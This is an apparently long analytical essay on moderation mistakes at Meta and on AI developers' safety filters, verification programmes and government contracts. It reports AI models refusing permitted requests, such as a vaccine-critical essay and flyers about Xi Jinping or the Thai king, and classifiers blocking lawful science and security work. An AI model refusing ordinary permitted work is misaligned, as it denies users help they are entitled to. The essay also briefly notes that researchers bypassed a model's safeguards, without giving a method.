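A company can make reviewers more consistent by giving them detailed rules that leave little to interpret. In its reply to the Board's opinion on home addresses, Meta said it left newsworthiness decisions to specialists because weighing public interest against harm requires discretion that "could introduce bias or inconsistency if applied at scale".

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling on a permanent ban, the Oversight Board warned that overly prescriptive guidance can lead to "a robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm. It also warned that reviewers with too much discretion can reach unjustifiably different outcomes from the same information. The Board wanted more detailed guidance that still allowed reviewers to consider context.

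The research gives Meta some support. Arab annotators agreed more when they had rules to apply, and detailed instructions also made the models in the Bluesky study more accurate. Up to a point, a company can make its decisions both more consistent and better. The two goals start to conflict when a rule relies on something that is easy to check but has little to do with harm, such as the number of news outlets that had published an address, which Meta counted.

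Language models could ease the trade-off because they can apply long, nuanced instructions to every case. Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's content policy, far more than a person can keep in mind while reviewing a queue of posts. A model can read the whole policy for each post. It could also apply the kind of balancing test that Meta doesn't let frontline reviewers use, without the variation that comes from thousands of people applying it separately.

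The Oversight Board used a model in this way in its refusal study. Its staff wrote criteria for what counted as a refusal, and a language model used them to sort the answers. On 390 answers that the staff had labelled separately, the model matched their labels 97% of the time (a kappa of about 0.95). But the question was narrow, and most refusals were obvious. When the three judges in the stress test applied the whole *Model Spec*, their kappa was only 0.42.

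A model given the full policy in its prompt also might not use all of it. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, its justifications cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. Some of the other rules may not have been relevant to any of the posts. But a developer that added an exception for journalists would still need to test whether its model applied it.

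Using one model also means that its bias affects everyone, whereas a prejudiced human reviewer affects only the cases in their own queue, and a colleague may reverse some of those decisions. The model's bias looks like consistency unless someone compares its decisions across groups. Decisions may also shift when the company replaces the model, even if the policy stays the same. In the stress test, switching the judge from Claude 4 Sonnet to o3 would have cut the number of answers marked as problematic by about a quarter.

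Models may be better used to find the cases that need human discretion. A company could run each case through several models and send the ones they disagree on to specialists. This would be more systematic than relying, as Meta does, on frontline reviewers to notice newsworthy posts. Models also tend to disagree on cases that people find hard.

### When all the models are wrong

This method fails when the models share a mistake. Suppose three models each get 10% of cases wrong and a company follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three make the same errors, the majority will be wrong in 10%, and the models' perfect agreement will make the decisions look reliable. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

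In one example from Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers concluded that this broke the *Model Spec*, which said that no topic was off limits and that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. It included a similar example, in which a model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. OpenAI could reply that the *Model Spec* also required factual accuracy, so it is debatable whether the refusal broke it. But a search for disagreement between the models would have missed this case, because they all refused.

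The refusals about repressive governments could go unnoticed for the same reason. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both refused every request for a flyer about Xi Jinping or the Thai king. A company that used these two models to check each other would have found that they agreed on every one of those requests. To catch such errors, it would have to ask people who know the subject to review a sample of the cases where the models agree.

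## How automated enforcement repeats a mistake

A reviewer who misjudges one post usually affects one user. Mistakes spread when software copies a decision to every matching post, when a classifier misreads every similar image, or when all the reviewers work from the same incomplete instructions. The Oversight Board ruled on a case of each kind in 2021 and 2022. Meta corrected each mistake only after the Board selected the case.

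### One wrong entry in an image bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, above words that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later, when it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it.

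The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a Media Matching Service bank, which stores hashes (digital fingerprints) of images that reviewers have already judged. When a post matches an entry, Meta's software can delete the post, cover it with a warning screen or leave it alone, depending on the bank's settings. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to this bank, which was for criminal organisations.

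Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. If the process worked as Meta described it, two people misjudged the cartoon in the same way. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. It later conceded that both decisions were wrong.

Of the 215 users who appealed the cartoon's removal, 210 (98%) won. The other five lost their appeals over the same harmless image. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the system could keep removing copies.

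Meta had a system for noticing this, and the successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team at about the time Meta removed the user's post. When the Board raised the case a month later, Meta still had not reviewed the entry and could not say when it would otherwise have done so. The appeals did not lead to a correction in the detector because nobody acted on the alert.

Meta did not restore the posts of users who had not appealed until the Board took the case. It then also reversed the strikes and account restrictions. The number of people affected is unknown. Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

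Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses enforcement against an image when a small number of appeals succeed and they make up a reasonable share of all the appeals, so that reviewers can look at the entry again. Meta already removed entries with high appeal rates from some established banks within 48 hours, but it would not set one deadline for every bank.

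A circuit breaker works best when copies appear gradually. But Meta can also scan posts that are already online, which is probably how it found a comment from 16 months earlier. A scan can remove every old copy before anyone has time to appeal. Pausing the entry is then too late to prevent the removals, and the company has to find and restore the posts itself.

Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates would mislead people because a later stage of enforcement may correct an earlier error. The cartoon case does little to support that argument, since the later stage reversed 210 removals without correcting their cause.

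### A nudity filter and a health campaign

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed women's nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post without human involvement. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Meta's rules expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness.

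Meta restored the post in early December, long after the campaign month had ended. It then asked the Board to drop the case because the two sides no longer disagreed. The Board refused, partly because Meta still owed the user a full explanation.

The Oversight Board and Meta also disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Board said the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. Meta denied this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said some users add the phrase to forbidden images to confuse its systems, so Meta could not exempt every post that contained the phrase. It also said breast cancer posts were very rare compared with nudity that broke the rules, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

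On either account, the classifier could detect nudity but not reliably identify its purpose. Meta said in the same reply that it typically automates removals only when software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. Its explanation undermines that assurance, because a classifier can get most permitted health images wrong and still be highly accurate overall if those images make up a tiny share of all nudity.

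In July 2021, Meta introduced a change that improved how its software uses text to recognise posts about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, over 30 days in early 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. This is good evidence that the change had an effect, but the figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers left up, or how many health posts the software still removed.

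Similar mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* describes an animated video from Spain that taught women to check for signs of cancer. Meta removed the video nine years after a user posted it, and reversed the decision after the Board asked about it. The Board did not establish whether software or a person made the mistake.

In the Brazilian case, the Oversight Board had recommended that Meta continuously check a statistically representative sample of its automated removals, so that it could reverse mistakes and learn from them. According to the Board, Meta said it already did this but published nothing to demonstrate it. Meta also declined to guarantee that a person would review appeals against automated nudity removals, as the Board had recommended.

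Sampling is particularly useful for errors like the mistaken removal of breast cancer posts. These posts contain different pictures, so a successful appeal over one of them would not lead Meta to the others. The appeals over the Colombian cartoon, by contrast, all concerned the same entry in one bank.

### An exception that reviewers could not find

In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan and urged people to discuss his isolation in a Turkish prison. Öcalan helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group that the United States and the EU list as a terrorist organisation. Meta's software flagged the post. A moderator removed it as support for a dangerous individual, and a second moderator agreed.

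Meta had written guidance in 2017 that allowed people to discuss the prison conditions of such individuals, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's conditions. When it moved to a new review system in 2018, it failed to transfer the guidance. Meta discovered the omission only while preparing to defend its decision, and then restored the post.

The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* says that Meta "lost" the guidance for three years. The word fairly describes the effect, although the text still existed in a training annex. Meta accepted that moderators would have had difficulty finding it during normal work, and that the reviewer in this case did not have access to it. The fault was that the guidance did not reach the people who had to apply it. A second human review did not protect against this, because the second reviewer's instructions had the same gap.

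The public rules did not mention the exception either, so users could not point out that Meta was ignoring it. Meta told the Board that it was not technically feasible to find out how many other posts it had wrongly removed.

The Board also worried that the mistake had entered Meta's software. It asked Meta to remove any decisions affected by the missing guidance from the data used to train its classifiers. Meta declined, explaining that classifiers learn from moderators' answers to set questions about each post, and that the 2017 guidance was in supplementary material rather than in those questions.

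This does not resolve the Board's concern, because Meta also said that the supplementary material makes reviewers' decisions more accurate. If reviewers without it recorded permitted posts as violations, those errors could have become training data, wherever the guidance was stored. A classifier trained on them might then have learned to flag discussion of Öcalan's imprisonment, and restoring the guidance for human reviewers would not have corrected the classifier.

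### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when the software has no defects, most of its flags can be wrong because violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations with a chatbot break the rule on doxing, and that a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 99 conversations that broke the rule and about 1,000 that didn't. The classifier is right about 99.9% of all conversations, but only 9% of the ones it flags broke the rule.

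The result depends on the share of conversations that break the rule (*p*), the share of those that the classifier catches (*c*), and the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags (*f*):

share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0009999) ≈ 0.09

Catching every violation would hardly change this. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one innocent conversation in 10,000, about half of its flags would be correct. For 95% to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about five of the 999,900 innocent conversations.

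The base rate, or how common violations are, matters just as much. If 1% of the conversations broke the rule instead of 0.01%, the same classifier would correctly flag 9,900 conversations and wrongly flag 990, so 91% of its flags would be correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier that works well against a common problem, such as spam, will be accurate enough to justify banning people for a rare one.

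One remedy is to use a classifier that takes little compute to select suspicious conversations and a more accurate one to decide which of them break the rule. If the first selected 100,000 of the million conversations, including nearly all the violations, about one in 1,000 of those would break the rule instead of one in 10,000. A second classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would flag about 100 conversations by mistake, rather than the 1,000 it would flag if it checked the full million. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same kind of harmless request, the second will correct few of the first one's mistakes.

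### False positives in AI safeguards

Anthropic uses this two-stage design in filters that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer system, run alongside normal use, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version.

At the newer rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags instead of 3,800. Both totals include correct flags as well as false positives. But people who want help with such weapons are presumably rare, so a large share of the flags could be wrong even at the newer rate.

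An average across all traffic can also hide a high error rate for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the earlier system on harmless chemistry questions. The system wrongly flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests developers can reduce the problem by spending more on computing.

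Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because the model was much better at cybersecurity and biology. When the filters catch a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, Anthropic said fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) noted, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions interrupted by mistake.

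| Safeguard | What the figure measures | Rate | Includes correct flags? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 weapons classifiers | Share of real traffic flagged | 0.38% | Yes |
| 2026 weapons classifiers | Share of real traffic flagged | 0.05% | Yes |
| 2025 weapons classifiers | Harmless MMLU chemistry questions flagged | 1.5% | No |
| 2025 weapons classifiers | Harmless GPQA chemistry questions flagged | 26% | No |
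| Fable 5 at launch | Share of sessions with a fallback | Under 5% | Yes |

The figure for Fable 5 is not directly comparable with the others because a session can contain many messages. A filter that stopped one message in 1,000 at random would interrupt about 5% of 50-message sessions.

An outside test of Fable 5 found much more disruption on difficult science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA fell from 93% to 56% with its safeguards on. If the safeguards caused the whole drop, they interfered with more than a third of the questions. Students and researchers who ask such questions would have had their work disrupted far more often than the average user.

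Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company deliberately blocks, even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic calls a block a false positive only when the classifier is not meant to block that kind of request. The classifiers are meant to block some lawful work, so those blocks don't count as false positives. Anthropic expected to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, until it could better identify legitimate testers. It also blocked a large fraction of lower-risk requests, a category that includes identifying people from public sources.

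A tester with the owner's permission does not break the usage policy, but blocking their request would not count as a classifier error under this definition. Even a precise false-positive rate from Anthropic would therefore understate how often its filters block people who have not broken any rules.

### Blocks as evidence against a user

These error rates support Anthropic's position that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Waiting for several flags before acting gives less protection to users whose harmless requests are often flagged. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests at random, the chance that it would flag three given requests would be one in a billion. If it wrongly flagged 26% of a chemist's questions, as the 2025 classifiers did with GPQA, the chance would be about one in 57. A chemist who uses Claude every day could soon have a long record of blocks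 without having done anything wrong. A person should read the conversations before the developer treats such a record as a pattern of misuse.

A single harmless passage can also cause repeated blocks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so a user can trigger a block with text they did not write. If they switch back to Fable after a fallback, the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the filter again.

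Some API customers, who connect their own software to Claude, may also have to pay for a mistaken block. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before Claude produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but its help page does not give the rates.

### Known images and new ones

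Anthropic separates image matching from classifiers in its figures on child sexual abuse material. It compares the hashes of images uploaded to its own products with databases of known abuse images, and uses a classifier to look for abuse images that are not in the databases.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 15,079 reports made in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 and the classifier for 2,018. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking. These three figures add up to 254 fewer than the published total, and the page does not explain the gap.

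The separate counts are useful because the two methods make different kinds of mistakes. A wrong entry in a hash database would cause a false report each time someone uploaded that image, as with the Colombian cartoon, but deleting the entry would fix the problem. A classifier can be wrong about images that have nothing obvious in common, so correcting one error may not prevent the next.

The figures don't show how many reports of either kind were correct. Accuracy matters more for these reports than for blocked answers, since a false report could expose an innocent person to a police investigation.

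### Getting mistakes back to the filter

Meta had 215 appeals to learn from, but chatbot users often don't dispute a wrong block. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks through a feedback button and says the reports help it narrow the filters. A developer also needs to check a random sample of blocked requests itself.

Anthropic has shown that it can correct a filter that is too broad. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had rewritten the classifier's written rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Much of the improvement came from narrowing a block that Anthropic had deliberately made too wide, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly the company would notice an accidental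 error.

Anthropic responded faster to a missed violation than it narrowed its biology filter. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time, though it acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging. The narrower biology filter took about eight weeks from launch. The difference is understandable given the possible harm and government pressure, but it means a developer's filters can easily become stricter faster than they become more accurate.

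To avoid the failure in the Colombian case, a developer could record which filter and which rule caused each block or ban. When a user wins an appeal, the developer could find other people affected by the same rule and reverse those decisions too. Someone would have to be responsible for making these corrections by a deadline.

Written rules for classifiers also make it easier to prevent a loss like the one in the Öcalan case. Anthropic, for example, could keep a set of requests that its exception for journalism should allow and test its filters on them after every change. If a new version blocked them, Anthropic would know before any journalist had to complain.

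## Different rules for powerful or verified users

A wrong flag does much less damage if a person checks the post before Meta removes it. Meta guarantees this check for only some accounts. Under its cross-check programme, flagged posts from listed accounts stay online while people review them again. This programme sent the German news agency's passport photograph to specialists.

In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, and reported that Meta's cross-check programme had exempted influential users from normal moderation. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board sent Meta 74 questions, and Meta fully answered 58. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, explains how the programme worked.

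### Who got the extra review

Meta drew its lists from six groups:

- governments and other civic figures
- people and organisations involved in major world events
- media organisations, businesses and creators, including advertisers
- accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake
- accounts where a mistake could create legal trouble for Meta
- accounts whose posts Meta was already reviewing

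It also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake.

When software or a reviewer flagged a listed user's post, a regional team checked it first. If that team found a violation, the post went to specialists, who could apply exceptions such as the newsworthiness allowance. The specialists could also pass the post to other departments and finally to Meta's senior leadership. A post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it.

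The process stopped as soon as any reviewer found no violation, so each extra review gave a post another chance to stay up. If two extra reviewers each wrongly and independently cleared 10% of violations, together they would leave up 19%.

Reviews were also slow. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Oversight Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so many of these removals came too late to prevent much harm. In 2021, according to press reports that the Board cites, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and people viewed it 56 million times.

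Ordinary users had weaker protection. From late 2021, an algorithm also selected flagged posts from any account for extra review, based on factors such as their likely reach and the chance that the flag was wrong. But reviewers had to handle listed accounts first, and if nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. When reviewers did reach these posts, they found that 70% to 80% broke no rule. The flags on the posts they never reached may have been less likely to be wrong, but Meta probably removed many harmless posts because it had too few reviewers.

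### Meta's defence and the Board's objections

Meta made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even at 99% accuracy it would have made about a million daily mistakes. In its updated post *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta says it built cross-check to prevent excessive enforcement. It gave the Board examples of people the programme could protect, including journalists in conflict zones, members of minorities who repost abuse to condemn it, and women who share photographs of breast reconstruction.

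Meta's figures partly support this defence. Depending on the period, reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of listed users' flagged posts. Cross-check prevented many wrong removals when the rate was near 90%, but when it was near 30%, about seven in ten of the posts that Meta left up during the review broke its rules. Reviewers may have cleared some posts under exceptions that frontline reviewers could not apply, so the first reviewer had not necessarily made a mistake. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

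The Board agreed that Meta needed some way to catch its mistakes, but concluded that the company had designed cross-check mainly to serve its business interests. Meta applied its highest sensitivity label to accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive, but had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to list. Meta also said it generally preferred to leave up rule-breaking posts from listed users rather than risk wrongly removing their posts, because of the "perception of censorship".

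Listed users' posts were also more likely to be judged under all of Meta's rules. Meta said the same policies applied to everyone, but cross-check sent only about 0.01% of flagged content to reviewers who could apply all of them. A listed politician's post was guaranteed to reach someone who could grant an exception before Meta removed it, but an ordinary user's post had no such guarantee.

Accounts with large audiences arguably deserve extra care, since a wrong removal deprives more people of the post. Their harmful posts also reach more people, so audience size justifies reviewing their posts quickly, but not leaving severe violations online while they await review.

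### What Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to clear the backlog and, where it could, to separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons. It said it already removed some extremely severe content during review and would explore doing more.

By mid-2023, Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). Meta reported that the time it took to resolve 90% of the cases created in the first half of that year fell by 96% compared with the previous six months, although the remaining 10% may include the slowest cases. Meta had also cut a separate list of "technical corrections", which automatically exempted particular accounts from particular rules, by 55%. It had been applying about 1,000 of these a day.

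Meta refused to let users apply for a place on the lists, arguing that people would try to game an application system. It also refused to mark listed accounts publicly, because this could make them targets and encourage their owners to test the limits. Becoming a target is a serious concern for a dissident, but the Board had asked for compulsory marking only of groups such as state actors, political candidates, business partners and media organisations, and a president is already an obvious target. Without the marks, the public can't check whether the programme protects the people Meta uses to justify it.

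Enrolling journalists was still a problem more than three years after the opinion. In January 2026, Meta agreed to carry out part of a newer recommendation to seek out and enrol journalists in places that repress the media. The work was still in progress in June.

### Anthropic's contracts with governments

Cross-check changed how Meta enforced its rules, but an AI developer can change the rules themselves for a particular customer. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately limit the harm. The policy doesn't specify which governments qualify or which prohibitions Anthropic may relax. It ordinarily prohibits using Claude for weapons targeting or battlefield management, so an exception could matter a great deal to an army.

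In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over these limits. Reuters first reported it in January, according to Amos Toh's *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* in Tech Policy Press. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to make "any lawful use" of Claude, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*.

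Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and label the company a "supply-chain risk". Fortune (2026) reported that the label would stop any company doing business with the department from using Anthropic's models. Officials also raised the possibility of overriding the restrictions through the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. A meeting between Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not settle the dispute. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to remove the two safeguards (PPC Land, 2026).

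The department confirmed the designation in a letter on 4 March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the designation was not "legally sound" and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. He also read it as narrower than the original threat, covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*, so both sides had reason to want an agreement.

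The department argued that the government, rather than a supplier, should decide how it uses the technology. Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* records that the Pentagon official Emil Michael urged Anthropic to "cross the Rubicon" and accept this. The democratic case for that view is that voters and courts can hold a government to account, while nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on military operations. The case for Anthropic's restrictions is that the law may not yet prohibit everything a capable AI system makes possible. For example, if analysing people's data on a huge scale is legal, a promise to use Claude only lawfully does not prevent it.

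The Wikipedia article also says OpenAI rushed to make a deal with the department without the constraints Anthropic had sought. This second-hand description is not reliable evidence of the contract's exact terms. But if it is broadly right, a developer's refusal may have little effect on what a government can do, because the government can buy a similar model elsewhere.

Cross-check protected people who could cause trouble for Meta's executives. A government has much more power over an AI developer, because it can regulate the company as well as buy from it. That makes private negotiation a weak safeguard for people outside it, such as those a government might surveil. In this case, the public learned what the two sides disagreed about because the press reported it and Amodei published statements. The public might not have learned about a dispute that ended in a quiet compromise.

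### Looser safeguards for verified users

Some people need help that a developer's filters normally block. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from the classifiers that restricted its models' output, after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. It now runs more formal programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access.

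| Level | Who may apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, with up to 75 approved users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for such tests | Two weeks, currently longer |
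| Specialized Access | Organisations only, with up to 25 approved users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | None |

Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can submit a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. Without this alternative, the programme would favour firms that already have a reputation.

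The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters. Members must still follow the usage policy, and they may not carry out activities such as extortion or denial-of-service attacks at any level. In return for fewer blocks, they also give up some privacy, because Anthropic by default requires them to let it retain data to monitor for misuse.

Approved members can still be blocked by mistake. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told a member that they could submit a suspected false positive through a special form and that its team would review the block. Other users can report a block with the feedback button, but Anthropic does not promise that a person will look at their case. Cross-check gave listed users a similar advantage, although Anthropic's members get it by proving what they do.

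Anthropic's programme page describes no appeal for refused applicants. They can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying works well if the first application lacked a document, but is less useful if Anthropic misjudged complete evidence, because nothing on the page guarantees that a different person will review the new application or that applicants will learn why they were refused.

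An earlier version of Anthropic's page listed possible reasons for ineligibility. Anthropic considered whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and was more cautious about firms that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. The later version omits this list, which would have helped a refused applicant work out whether better evidence could change the result.

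The US government helps review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. It may know about threats that Anthropic cannot see, but it also gains influence over which foreign companies can test their defences with the strongest tools. According to the earlier version of the page, members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic programme, would move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

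Anthropic also developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It gives approved scientists access to Claude Mythos, the same model as Claude Fable but with looser safeguards for their field. When Anthropic published *Made with Fable 5.1*, it had enrolled the first participants, but only a set of US organisations could use Mythos. A vaccine researcher in Kenya could have needed Mythos as much as one in Boston and still been unable to use it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners.

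OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause researchers considerable difficulty. When vetting institutions, it looks for signs of good governance and safety, including controls on biological hazards. The programme is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

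### Telling need from status

An exception can be based on need, meaning what someone does and whether they can do it safely, or on status, meaning who they are or what they are worth to the company. Most of these arrangements mix the two.

| Arrangement | Main basis | Are the criteria public? | Who decides? | What can outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's cross-check | Status, business value and the cost of mistakes | Broad categories only | Meta | Some figures, but not who is listed |
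| Anthropic's government contracts | The customer's public role | A general test only | Anthropic, in negotiation with the customer | Little, unless a dispute becomes public |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Checked need | Yes, in detail for Red Team Access | Anthropic, with the US government for the top level | The rules, but no approval or refusal figures on the programme page |
| Anthropic's life sciences programme | Checked need, with US organisations first | Not in the launch announcement | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | That the first participants have joined |
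| OpenAI's life sciences programme | Checked need and a service agreement | In general terms | OpenAI | No published results known |

Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to a test of need, and it weakens Meta's claim that an application system is unworkable. Anthropic deals with the risk of applicants gaming the system by checking identities and asking for evidence it can verify independently. Meta would have far more potential applicants, but it could start with one group, such as journalists in countries that repress the media.

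Even the cyber programme treats some people with the same need differently. A freelance tester hired by a hospital to attack its network can't get Red Team Access, while an employee of a testing firm can. Anthropic has a plausible reason, since it requires controls that a freelancer may struggle to provide, such as background checks and company-managed devices. OpenAI's requirement for a service agreement is harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because a small laboratory could have excellent biosafety controls and no contract.

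Developers could let outsiders check for such patterns by publishing how many people and organisations applied to each programme and how many were refused, by country and type of applicant. Meta's worry about making listed users into targets wouldn't apply, because totals don't name anyone.

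## Penalties: warnings, strikes and permanent bans

Cross-check gave some users more chances to avoid a penalty. On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled in its first case about permanently disabling an account, the heaviest penalty Meta can impose. Users can't bring such cases to the Board, so Meta referred this one as a pilot.

### Threats against a journalist

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Meta referred five of its posts, made between December 2024 and July 2025, to the Oversight Board. Two were pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third called her a "whore". Another used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The remaining post was a photograph of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, with a call to deport them.

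The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline, and that his followers had sent her many threats. Meta did not review either bullseye picture promptly. It acted only after she complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her case twice. The first time, Meta removed the sexual insult and gave the account a strike, but did nothing about the threats. The second time, it found the threats and banned the man, including his other accounts.

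The Board upheld the ban. It found that the pictures were not figurative threats of the kind it has protected in political speech, and that there was no public interest in keeping them up. Meta had also restricted the account ten times before, and the man had ignored those penalties. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the man kept posting on other companies' platforms. Still, the ban cut him off from most of his audience, which mattered because his followers were also sending threats. A long suspension might have done the same for a while, but Instagram had no such penalty, so Meta never had to compare a suspension with a ban.

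### Two routes to a ban

Meta can ban an account for accumulated strikes or for a single violation. When it removes a post for a violation, it may also record a strike against the account. It does not add strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, but the limit is four years for more severe violations. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta permanently bans an account that reaches a set number of strikes, with a separate threshold for severe strikes. Strikes expire after a year.

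Meta skips these steps and bans an account for a single violation only if it considers the violation egregious. Examples include posting child sexual exploitation material and making threats that create a genuine risk of physical harm. Meta decides these cases individually, looking at factors such as the user's recent activity. The Instagram account was close to the strike threshold but had not reached it, so Meta banned it for the two threats and cited the strikes as further support.

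Strikes give people time to learn the rules, and a wrong strike usually does limited damage. But a system that waits for repeated violations is too slow for a death threat. Banning someone after a single violation is fast enough, but it requires better evidence because one mistake can take away their whole account.

### Gaps in Meta's penalties

Users have to consult several pages to work out Meta's penalty rules, and two of those pages conflict. Meta says on one page that users may receive a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, but on another that this penalty starts at ten.

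The Oversight Board also found that Meta suspends Facebook accounts for policy violations but not Instagram accounts. Before a ban, the main restriction on Instagram is losing the ability to broadcast live, which only users with more than 1,000 followers have and many never use. This helps explain why ten restrictions, seven lasting 30 days, had so little effect on a man who made his threats in ordinary posts. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only for a set period, which would take away the ability he had abused, posting.

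Meta has no penalty for egregious violations between the ordinary strike system and a permanent ban. Someone with a clean record who posts one serious threat in anger, then deletes it and apologises, could either lose the account permanently or get little more than a strike. The Board thought a long, fixed-term suspension might be fairer when there are mitigating factors. Meta already has such suspensions for public leaders during civil unrest.

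### Complaints from banned users

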